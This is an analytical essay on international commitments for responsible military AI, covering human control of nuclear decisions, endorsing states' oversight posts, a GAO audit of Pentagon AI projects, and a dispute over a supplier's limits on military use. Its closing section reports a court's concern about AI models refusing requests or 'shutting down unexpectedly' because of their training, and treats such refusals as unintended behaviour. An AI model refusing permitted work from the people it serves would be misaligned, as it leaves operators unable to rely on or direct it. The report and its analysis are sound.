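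The design most clearly at odds with Paragraph J is a drone that keeps attacking and whose only safeguard is a radio off-switch. The drone has the feature that the paragraph gives as an example, but jamming is among the first things an enemy will try, and the switch stops working as soon as the jamming succeeds.

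## Decisions on nuclear weapons

The clauses on oversight, responsibility and safeguards apply to many kinds of military AI, and none specifies a particular order that a human must give. A sentence on nuclear weapons comes closest. Under the February 2023 text of the Political Declaration, reproduced by Inside Unmanned Systems, states should keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. This was the second of the twelve guidelines, directly before the one on senior officials.

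The United States deleted the sentence from the November text. The Seoul summit put it back in paragraph 5 of the Blueprint, but the Pathways from A Coruña do not mention nuclear weapons. Governments have said little in public about the reasons for these changes, so some of the explanations are guesses.

### What the sentence covers

The sentence covers the steps before and after the decision. Informing the decision means detecting a launch, judging whether it is real and reporting it to the decision-maker. Executing it means checking that the order is genuine, passing it on and firing.

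The word "critical" limits which actions the commitment covers. Telling a president that missiles are on the way is clearly critical to a launch decision, while scheduling repairs to missile trucks is not. Software that chooses which of forty sensor alerts an analyst sees first is somewhere in between, and each state has to judge such cases for itself.

Some early press coverage made the guideline sound like a ban on AI. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* described it as keeping the technology from "any involvement" in the use of nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* was more accurate, because the guideline requires human control but does not ban AI involvement. For example, an early-warning center could use AI to sort satellite images if officers could check and overrule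 the result.

People need enough time to control a decision about nuclear weapons. An officer who has ninety seconds to confirm a warning is involved but hardly in control, and the sentence on nuclear weapons requires both. In a commentary on AI in nuclear command systems, RSIS adds that a program's recommendations can seem more objective than a person's, which makes automation bias more likely under pressure. There is also little data for training or testing such programs, and one that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis.

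### A machine, a leader or a council

Fortune (2024) summarized the Blueprint's version as meaning that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. The Blueprint's sentence does not quite state this. It provides for human involvement before and after the decision and describes the decision itself as "sovereign".

The wording still excludes a machine from making the decision. If a government gave a program the power to order a launch and missile crews had to obey, the crews would be involved but no human would control the launch. If the crews were free to refuse, the program's order would amount to a recommendation and they would make the decision. The word "sovereign" supports the same conclusion, since a sovereign decision is an act of a state, and a state acts through the people and bodies its law authorizes.

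The sentence does not specify which humans must be in control. If a president decides alone, after hearing from officers who have checked the warning, and other officers carry out the order, humans are in control throughout. They are also in control if a council of five has to agree unanimously. The sentence does not require a minimum number of people, a second opinion or a vote, or that the officers who carry out the order have a right to refuse it.

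The word "sovereign" lets each state choose who decides, although the drafters could have named an office, such as the head of government. In China, for example, nuclear forces carry out the orders of the Central Military Commission, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The ministry's description of nuclear command does not explain how the Commission reaches a decision, but the sentence containing "sovereign" would apply whether its members vote or its chairman decides.

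### The deletion in 2023

The best account of the deletion comes from Michael Depp of CNAS, who wrote in March 2024 that many of the states joining the Declaration were reluctant to agree to constraints on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimize them. SIPRI's shorter account agrees with his, but neither is an official American explanation.

A government that considers any use of nuclear weapons unacceptable may want humans in charge of them and still object to a text that treats their use as a sovereign decision. Such governments can call for human control in different terms. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that, at a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 75 countries committed to abolishing these weapons, called on all nuclear-armed states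 to keep them under human control. In the same declaration, the parties called for an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

Depp considered the deletion far more important than the other changes to the Declaration and wanted the United States to revive the norm, in another forum if necessary. His first choice was the regular meetings of the five permanent members of the Security Council on nuclear issues. If China and Russia refused, the United States, Britain and France could take the sentence to the wider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Depp expected resistance from Russia in particular, which he said "champions nuclear systems that blur the line of human control".

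The sentence has not been restored to the Declaration. China coordinated the five powers' meetings from August 2024 to August 2025. Its foreign ministry says their experts discussed nuclear policy and strategic risks in Dubai in December 2024, but its account does not mention AI.

### Seoul and China's objection

The wording in REAIM's Blueprint is nearly the same as in the February text, with two differences. The February text addressed states, whereas the Blueprint calls it "especially crucial" to maintain human control but does not specify who must do so. The Blueprint adds that this is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This addition was probably meant to reassure the states that had objected in 2023, though there is no published account of the negotiations to confirm it.

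China did not endorse the Blueprint, as DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reported. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* gives the language on human involvement in nuclear decisions as China's main reason, but does not quote a Chinese official. However, GZERO Media (2024) noted on the day the Blueprint was adopted that the White House had already disclosed that China refused to commit to leaving such decisions to humans. The evidence for this reason is therefore fairly good, but part of it comes from the United States, China's main rival.

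About two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Either China had changed its position or it had never objected to human decision-making itself. It may have objected to the Blueprint's wider scope, since the joint affirmation covers only the decision, whereas the Blueprint also covers the actions that inform and execute it.

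| Arrangement | Fits the February text and the Blueprint? | Fits the China–US affirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| One president decides alone | Yes | Yes |
| A council decides, and every member must agree | Yes | Yes |
| Software reports an attack straight to the president, and nobody can check the report | No | Probably |
| A president sets up a system in advance that launches if it detects an attack | No | Arguable |
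| A program decides whether to launch | No | No |

In the fourth arrangement, a human made a decision, perhaps years earlier, so a government could claim that it had kept its commitment to the other president. But no human controls the detection or the launch, and the Blueprint's wording covers both.

China's foreign ministry says the country is improving its early warning, command and control, and rapid response, among other capabilities. A government with such plans might promise that a human will decide but avoid promises about the software that supports the decision. This is an inference, and China may instead have preferred a direct understanding with Washington to endorsing American wording at a summit it did not host.

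### What the nuclear-armed states have said themselves

The sentence began as national policy. Depp notes that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of US nuclear policy, contains similar language. By the time he wrote, the United States, Britain and France had also issued a joint statement that used the same words and called them "long-standing policy".

France and Britain appear to stand by their joint statement with the United States, since the UN General Assembly took note of their affirmation in December 2025. The Assembly did not name the United States alongside them and did not explain why.

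China repeated the substance of the 2024 affirmation in its NPT report of April 2026, so China still stands by it. It is less clear whether the United States does, because President Biden made the affirmation two months before leaving office and President Trump's administration has taken a different view of international texts on military AI.

According to Depp, India, Pakistan and Israel had made no statements about human control of their nuclear weapons as of March 2024. Israel has since endorsed the Political Declaration, but only the November 2023 version, which omits the earlier version's sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

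### The vote on resolution 80/23

In October 2025, Mexico and five other states, including Austria and Kazakhstan, proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of using AI in these systems. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

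The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. "Demands" is stronger than any verb in the four texts on military AI, but like them, the resolution is not legally binding. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), "nuclear-weapon States" means only China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. If the term has the same meaning here, the resolution does not urge India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan to publish such policies, though its demand for human control and oversight still covers them.

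The resolution is broader than the February sentence in that it applies to whole systems and is not limited to "critical" actions. It leaves who decides just as open, so either a single leader or a council would satisfy it.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favor. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025), Argentina and Burundi were the only other states to vote against the draft in committee.

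The objections RSIS reports were mostly to the resolution's text and to the forum. Russia considered it premature for the General Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Britain, France and the United States said the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command and control, and China gave similar reasons. Pakistan complained that the resolution covered too few of the risks and did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and what they disclose.

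A vote against the resolution is weak evidence that a government wants machines to make the decision. Britain and France, for example, opposed a text that quotes their own policy of human control. Their explanation does suggest that they see a use for AI in these systems, which that policy allows. RSIS also suspects that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. That is plausible, especially for governments that already accept human control, but it is RSIS's interpretation, and the governments did not give it as a reason.

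States without nuclear weapons also had reservations, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favor but said that the text did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons, and that one passage confused ordinary digital faults with weaknesses unique to AI. Egypt also voted in favor, but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in search of agreement and had still seen the nuclear-weapon states "turn their back".

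### The omission from the Pathways

Two months after that vote, REAIM's Pathways left the sentence out. The Global Commission announced in The Hague had gone much further, recommending a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorize nuclear use. A separate RSIS commentary calls the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, and cites the vote on resolution 80/23 as evidence.

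This better explains the lack of a treaty proposal than the omission of the old sentence. Of the 45 states on the Spanish foreign ministry's list, only Britain, France and Pakistan have nuclear weapons. Britain and France already follow the sentence as national policy, so they had little reason to oppose it in a non-binding text. The drafters may have left it out to win over China, which is not on the list, or because they thought the subject was out of place in a document about practical steps. No government appears to have given a reason in public.

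The Pathways did not retract the sentence either. The document builds on the Blueprint and invites its endorsers to promote the Blueprint's principles to their industries. The United States endorsed the Blueprint in 2024 but did not endorse the Pathways. So the last REAIM text it endorsed still contains the sentence that it wrote, deleted and then accepted again in Seoul.

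## How endorsing states have followed up

States that endorsed the Political Declaration promised to implement its ten measures, release appropriate information about their progress and continue discussions with one another. They held one plenary meeting, in March 2024, and the process stopped in 2025. Some governments have created posts or reviews that resemble the oversight described in Paragraph C, but it is usually hard to tell whether they did so because of the Declaration.

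### The plenary meeting of March 2024

When the United States presented the November text, it promised "a regular dialogue among endorsing states" starting in early 2024, as Steene and Jenks note. The first session took place on 19 and 20 March at the University of Maryland. CISSM, the university research center that co-hosted it, counted 161 participants, some of them online, from 60 countries (*Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*). According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, 46 of the 60 were endorsing states, including the United States, and 14 were observers. The Declaration had 54 endorsers by then, so about eight did not take part.

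Before the governments met behind closed doors, a State Department official told Breaking Defense that the agenda would cover every military application of AI, from uncrewed weapons to software for maintenance and personnel. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were turning the measures into policy, and Pentagon staff presented an online toolkit for applying its AI principles. Delegates repeatedly raised unintended bias, because a system trained on skewed data may mistake civilians for fighters. The official also thought the invitation had been useful, because each government had to work out which of its agencies dealt with the subject.

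Two weeks later, Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, gave an example of what the endorsing states had been discussing. In Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), Stewart described an armed force that designs an AI system for one purpose and then switches it to another during an operation without adapting it, which can turn a harmless system into a high-consequence one. The interviewers also asked about reports that Israel was using a program called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza, with little human checking. Stewart would not discuss the reports and said only that countries should take steps to prevent automation bias. The answer is consistent with a process in which governments exchange methods and do not judge one another's operations.

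### Three working groups

The endorsing states set up three working groups, which were to spend a year on the details and then report to a second plenary in 2025.

| Working group | Chairs | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses, testing, safeguards (including deactivation) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Appropriate care, auditable documentation, training |
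| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, unintended bias |

Together the groups covered every measure except Paragraph A, the general duty to adopt the others. The United States chose the technical group because, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense, it had a "particular comparative advantage" there. It arguably had one in senior oversight too, because the Pentagon had required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons since 2012. But Austria, a neutral country campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons, led the work on the oversight clause without a co-chair.

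The Austrian-led group does not appear to have published anything. Endorsing states therefore have no common explanation of who counts as a senior official, which applications are high-consequence or what effective oversight involves. Slightly more material is available from the accountability group, since the paper *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* supported its work. Just Security's early 2026 account of the whole process mentions one plenary and the creation of the working groups before the process stopped, and the second plenary seems never to have taken place.

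American officials had hoped for a plenary every year, each hosted by a different endorsing state, with workshops and wargames in between. Madeline Mortelmans, then the acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, said after the first meeting that it was important that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper".

### Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers

Britain has the most visible set of oversight posts. Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), an internal directive that the UK Ministry of Defence made public in November 2024 as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires each organization under the ministry to nominate a Responsible AI Senior Officer. By October 2025, 17 had done so, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the first public report on the scheme. They include the army, navy and air force, the procurement agency,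 the nuclear weapons manufacturer AWE, the ministry's police force and the agency that makes nautical charts.

The ministry calls these officers "senior Defence leaders" without specifying a rank. They ensure their organization has procedures for handling AI's ethical risks, oversee training and submit a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. They may delegate much of this to specialists.

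The officers have little power over individual systems. They do not test or certify AI, and they are not responsible for "direct operational deployment". Project teams manage most risks themselves and pass only the more significant ones upward. The ministry describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", and its description mentions no power to stop a project.

Suppose the British Army buys a program that recommends artillery targets. Engineers and testers decide whether it works, and commanders decide when to use it. The army's senior officer makes sure that the engineers had a proper procedure and that somebody assessed the ethical risks, then reports on the army's AI as a whole at the end of the year. On Steene and Jenks's reading of Paragraph C, senior officials have to follow the development and deployment of AI in particular. The British officer does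 this for the whole army but may never look closely at the targeting program. A government could still call such oversight effective if news of problems reliably reached the officer.

The British directive, JSP 936, is broader than the Declaration in one respect, because it applies to every defense project that includes AI and nobody has to decide first whether an application is high-consequence. Its wording is also firmer, with "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice, whereas all ten measures in the Declaration use "should". But the ministry also calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", and lets organizations that cannot yet comply plan how they will.

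In the 2025 report, the ministry describes its implementation of responsible AI as being at a "formative stage". More than half of its organizations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, while a minority said they were not yet using AI. Some of the senior officers relied on experts who helped them alongside their normal jobs. The report also predicts that research and procurement teams will hand over more AI systems, along with responsibility for them, to the forces that operate them. Some organizations are forming coordination groups so that oversight does not lapse at the handover, which is roughly where "development" ends and "deployment" begins in Paragraph C.

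Britain would probably have created the posts without the Declaration. The ministry presents them as a way of applying five ethical principles it adopted in 2022, before the Declaration existed. The timing allows for some influence, but not much, because defense organizations were already nominating an "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer", apparently an earlier name for the same post, two months after the Maryland plenary, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024).

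### Japan's review of research projects

Japan's follow-up is more closely linked to the Declaration. On 6 June 2025, Defense Minister Gen Nakatani announced guidelines on the responsible use of AI in researching and developing military equipment (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). In the guidelines, the ministry (2025) calls the Declaration "an important initiative" and summarizes it.

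The ministry had promised such guidelines in its AI strategy of July 2024, after considering how Japan should implement "the series of commitments". A later summary by Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) quotes this passage but leaves out the words that would identify the commitments. They may well be those in the Declaration, since Japan had endorsed it by then, but they could also be those in the REAIM Call to Action.

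The ministry reviews each project in three stages, first classifying the system by risk, then examining legal and policy questions, and finally carrying out a technical review. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'*, which draws on Japanese newspapers, reports that the ministry will not permit research or development of lethal weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The ministry can therefore stop a project earlier than the first stage of the American senior review. American officials can also approve autonomous weapons, whereas Japan has ruled out all lethal ones.

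It is less clear that senior officials exercise this power. The Japan Times identifies the people who screen projects only as ministry officials, and names objectivity as a challenge because the ministry is judging its own research. The screening also depends on how much companies will disclose about data they regard as their property, such as the data used to train a drone's targeting software, and reviewers can assess little without it.

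The guidelines cover research and development but not deployment, so they might satisfy the first half of Paragraph C if the reviewers are senior enough. If a Japanese ship received an approved system, Japan would need another arrangement to cover its deployment and a third for deciding who may use it.

### The Pentagon's chief AI officer

The United States has a post whose description is closer to Paragraph C than either of these. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) has the main responsibility for policy oversight of "developing and deploying AI" across the Department of Defense, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The 2021 memo that created the post made its holder the department's "senior official" for integrating AI, as quoted in the Congressional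 Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The memo came more than a year before the Declaration, so this post, like the British ones, did not result from it.

The role of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) covers targeting software and other AI that the senior review under Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But the CDAO issues guidance and the parts of the Pentagon carry it out, so the post is closer to the British model than to the senior review, in which each official can withhold approval.

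Until August 2025, the CDAO reported to the deputy secretary of defense. The office is now under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is also responsible for developing new technology. Paragraph C allows this, but the move adds a layer between the person overseeing AI and the people who could overrule a military service.

### What the auditors found

GAO checked whether the Pentagon followed its own guidance, not the Declaration. The guidance consists of six "tenets" from the deputy secretary's May 2021 memo and a 2022 plan with 64 tasks for implementing them. The tenets derive from the 2020 ethical principles that also influenced the Declaration, so the audit is indirect evidence about several of the Declaration's measures.

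The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the military services under it and Special Operations Command. Each answered questions about one AI project of its own, such as a system that recognizes targets automatically. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which gives these results:

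| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| At least one step to apply the tenet on governance | 10 had taken one |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | 9 had established them or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | 7 had taken steps |
| Requirements that match the tenets | 4 said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
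| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |

The last row is easy to misread, because a team that has identified risks has at least looked for them. The six may therefore be in better shape than the four. The three that did not know about monitoring are more worrying, since the safeguards in Paragraph J are of little use if nobody notices that a system is not working as intended. Still, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of the projects were at an early stage.

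GAO warned that its results, drawn from ten projects, cannot be generalized. Officials counted 378 projects across the department in February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher. The respondents were also describing their own work. The high score for oversight bodies is based on what components had written into guidance, which does not show that the bodies met or ever changed a project.

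The Pentagon's coordinating body, the Responsible AI Working Council, has existed since May 2021 but did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that four components told the auditors they had run into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out how others worked while it was building its own oversight structure. The council still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets.

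The office that runs the program was also short-staffed. A 2023 memo had authorized ten positions, including one for an ethicist, and three were filled in February 2026. The office thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during its restructuring. In April 2026, four years after the Pentagon set the plan's 64 tasks, 29 were unfinished.

The Marine Corps also said that the department's responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, where much of the most dangerous work presumably takes place. The Air Force had too little access to the data and algorithms in commercial models, and Japan's reviewers face much the same difficulty.

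The Pentagon agreed to both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address its staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to NPR. Czyz also noted that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, so components were expected to follow them but had not strictly been ordered to. Officials risk even less by ignoring a foreign-policy declaration than by ignoring that memo.

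The survey predates the January 2026 strategy in which Defense Secretary Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force. That strategy redefined responsible AI to some extent by directing the Pentagon to use models without usage restrictions that "may limit lawful military applications". In a speech the same month, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". The department may therefore pay less attention to these tenets now than it did at the time of the 2025 survey.

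### The United States since 2025

Just Security reports that the Declaration's process stopped after President Trump took office in 2025. Other endorsing states could have called a meeting, but none appears to have done so.

The United States also changed its position at the United Nations. In 2024 it supported General Assembly resolution 79/239, which the hosts of the Seoul summit had introduced. The resolution put military AI on the Assembly's agenda and asked the secretary-general to collect the views of states and others. The secretary-general's report, published in August 2025, recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process". The REAIM organizers responded that October with a second resolution, now 80/58, which provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States voted against it.

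The US government, explaining its vote, warned that the resolution could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology and the United States of America's warfighters". It added that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

The remark about warfighters is the closest any government has come in this debate to objecting that international rules might affect who commands its forces. It is hard to defend as a description of the resolution, because three days of talks give nobody authority over American troops. It makes more sense as a worry about where such talks might lead, since the treaty that many states want on autonomous weapons would limit what commanders may order. But limiting orders is different from putting troops under a foreign commander, which none of the texts discussed at the UN or REAIM proposes.

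In February 2026 the United States declined to endorse the Pathways. Its January strategy had already permitted "any lawful use" of military AI, with no constraints beyond the law.

The United States does not appear to have officially withdrawn its endorsement of the Political Declaration. The reasons it gave at the UN do not apply well to the Declaration, which creates no global regime and lets each state decide who oversees its systems. The administration could therefore keep the endorsement without contradicting its position on sovereignty. However, the United States had also promised to continue discussions with the other endorsers and to promote the measures abroad, and it has visibly stopped leading that effort. The lack of a formal withdrawal may mean only that nobody in Washington saw a need for one.

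### Other forums in 2026

The Geneva exchanges went ahead in June without American support. They were informal, so states could discuss the secretary-general's report but not adopt rules on command or anything else. More informal dialogues are to follow in 2027 and 2028.

At the older talks on autonomous weapons in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and the proposal failed. On 21 November they agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States. The UN's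 disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a binding deal this year.

The new mandate leaves the content of the accord open. The parties could build on their earlier principle that weapons should operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control", or they could go further and specify how close to an attack a human decision has to be. Even building on the earlier principle would matter if the result were included in a treaty.

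Just Security predicted before the conference that a mandate short of full negotiations would bring loud calls to move the treaty to the General Assembly, where no single state can block it. It also predicted that states would then be unlikely to support a second formal process on military AI in general. If that is right, the talks most likely to produce binding rules will cover autonomous weapons, and the wider questions in Paragraph C, such as who oversees targeting software, will stay in informal dialogues.

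Britain has proposed a different venue, the G20. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal is about AI in general and does not list command of armed forces as a subject. However, the G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and neither the Political Declaration nor any REAIM text has had the support of all four.

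## Who may command under these texts

Every country has rules about who may give which orders to its armed forces, and the four texts mostly take those rules for granted. To show how far the texts themselves limit command, the table lists six cases in which someone breaks or changes the national rules, and shows whether any international clause applies.

| Case | Closest wording | Would it be a breach? |
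|---|---|---|
| A defense minister orders use without the approval that national law requires | Blueprint, paragraph 9(b), on national law | Of the Blueprint's principle, but probably not of the Political Declaration |
| A president sends orders around the chain of command | Declaration, introduction | Arguable |
| Two rival governments both command AI-equipped forces | Declaration, Paragraph A | Unclear, because it is uncertain whose forces count |
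| Officers seize power and rule by decree | Blueprint, paragraph 9(b) | Only until they change the law |
| A supplier alters or withholds a system | Declaration, Paragraphs I and J | Not by the supplier, but perhaps by the state |
| A government lawfully creates a new command | Declaration, Paragraph C | No |

### Orders outside national law

Suppose a country's law requires the cabinet's approval before the army can use drones that select their own targets. After a raid across the border, the defense minister doesn't ask the cabinet and orders a brigade to launch them. The drones work as designed, destroy four military trucks and harm no civilians.

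The minister has broken national law, but probably no clause of the Political Declaration. Paragraph B is about international law, which permits attacks on military trucks in an armed conflict. Paragraph C covers only senior officials' oversight of development and deployment, and the drones had that oversight. Paragraph G comes closest to applying, because the minister approved a use of military AI and so should have had training, but training would not have authorized the minister to give the order.

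REAIM's Blueprint goes further by stating in paragraph 9(b) that military AI "must be applied in accordance with applicable national and international law", so the minister's order is contrary to that principle. This is the only passage in the four texts that makes national law a general standard for military AI. However, endorsers only "acknowledge" the principle, and a foreign government that complained would have to argue about another country's cabinet rules. The corresponding paragraph of REAIM's Pathways mentions only international law, although the document's clause on legal reviews of weapons also mentions national law.

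Suppose a constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but requires orders to pass through the defense minister and the chief of staff. The president telephones the commander of a drone squadron and orders an attack that both the minister and the chief of staff oppose.

Under the Declaration's introduction, operations should take place "within a responsible human chain of command and control". A critic could argue that the president's order to a squadron commander falls outside the chain because it skips two links. The president could reply that the text requires only "a" chain, not the one in the constitution, and that the two of them form one because both are human and answerable. This reply would fail if the text read "the lawful chain of command". The Pathways encourage states to set out clear chains of command, but this state had already done so, and the president bypassed the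 chain it had set out.

American policy is more specific than the Declaration, which doesn't refer to any particular country's lines of authority. The rewritten directive that President Trump ordered must also make AI respect operational authorities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). An American officer could compare an order with the lines of authority in US law.

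### Rival governments and military rule

Libya endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in November 2023, when the country had two rival governments. The United Nations recognized the one in Tripoli, and the other, in the east, was allied with Khalifa Haftar's forces. In its statement launching the Declaration, the State Department credited "the governments of" the listed countries, including Libya, but did not say which Libyan government had joined. Presumably it was the one in Tripoli.

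Under Paragraph A, states should ensure that "their military organizations" adopt the measures. This would be hard to apply in Libya if both governments bought the same targeting software. If Haftar's forces were among Libya's military organizations, the Tripoli government had promised to make them adopt the measures, which it had no power to do. If they were not, the Declaration did not cover a large armed force in a state that had endorsed it.

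Each side could point to senior officials who oversaw the software and to a human chain of command, so both might comply with the other clauses. Which government may order a strike depends on Libyan law and on which government other states recognize, and none of the clauses helps to decide it. Libya is also missing from the list of Pathways endorsers published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so even the encouragement to set out clear chains of command does not apply to it.

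A military government would find it easier to comply. Suppose seven colonels overthrow the elected president of an endorsing state. They are senior enough to oversee AI programs, and they have a chain of command. Using AI-guided drones to seize the palace would break national law and so be contrary to paragraph 9(b) of the Blueprint. But a week later the colonels could issue a decree making their command lawful, and other states would then have no grounds to object under that paragraph.

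A state would remain an endorser after a change of government, because the change does not by itself cancel its commitments and the other endorsers have no procedure for suspending the state. The African Union, by contrast, does not let governments that come to power unconstitutionally take part in its activities.

### A supplier that refuses some uses

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk. The company had refused to drop its limits on military use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump wrote that the decision on how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Defense Secretary Hegseth told the company that its competitors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the department, not private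 companies, makes military decisions. Both sides therefore accepted that the state commands, but they disagreed about whether a supplier may refuse to support some of what it might order.

These statements come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which also examined how much control Anthropic had. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that the company has no access to its models once they are running in national security systems. The limits on use were only contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A monitoring feature in the government version recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them and the feature could not intervene. On 27 August the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing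 it.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

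The appeals court's worry applies even if Anthropic has no access to the deployed model, because a supplier's training has already influenced which requests the model refuses.

Neither court had to apply the Declaration. It addresses states, so only a state could breach it, not the company supplying the system. Whether a state does so depends on how the supplier influences the system. A contractual limit raises no issue, because the army agreed to it and can buy elsewhere. If a model may refuse some requests because of its training, the testing under Paragraph I should reveal this before an operation. A refusal that surprised a commander would probably count as unintended behavior under Paragraph J, and a second system in reserve might be an appropriate safeguard.

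A supplier that could remotely change or switch off a deployed model would be a bigger problem. An update during a battle would bypass the testing that Paragraph I requires throughout a system's life, and nobody in the chain of command would have ordered it. A state that accepted this arrangement for a weapon could hardly claim that its own commanders controlled the weapon.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) criticizes the California decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Thayer argues that the decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology that a mission depends on. This is a strong objection to remote control, but the court found that Anthropic had no such control. The objection is weaker against contractual limits, because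 the army knows in advance what it has agreed not to do. Thayer also accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be a new unified combatant command, which requires legislation. Vincent reports that the team setting it up intends to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December 2026 and to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress passes the law, nothing in the four texts prevents the command's creation. Paragraph C requires only that senior officials keep overseeing development and deployment during and after the move. The United States does not have to inform other endorsers.

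The team also shows that the word "senior" can refer to someone's position as well as their rank. Its chief executive, Owen West, is on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Its chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL with the enlisted rank of senior chief petty officer. Vincent calls both senior officials, which is reasonable because they report directly to the defense secretary.

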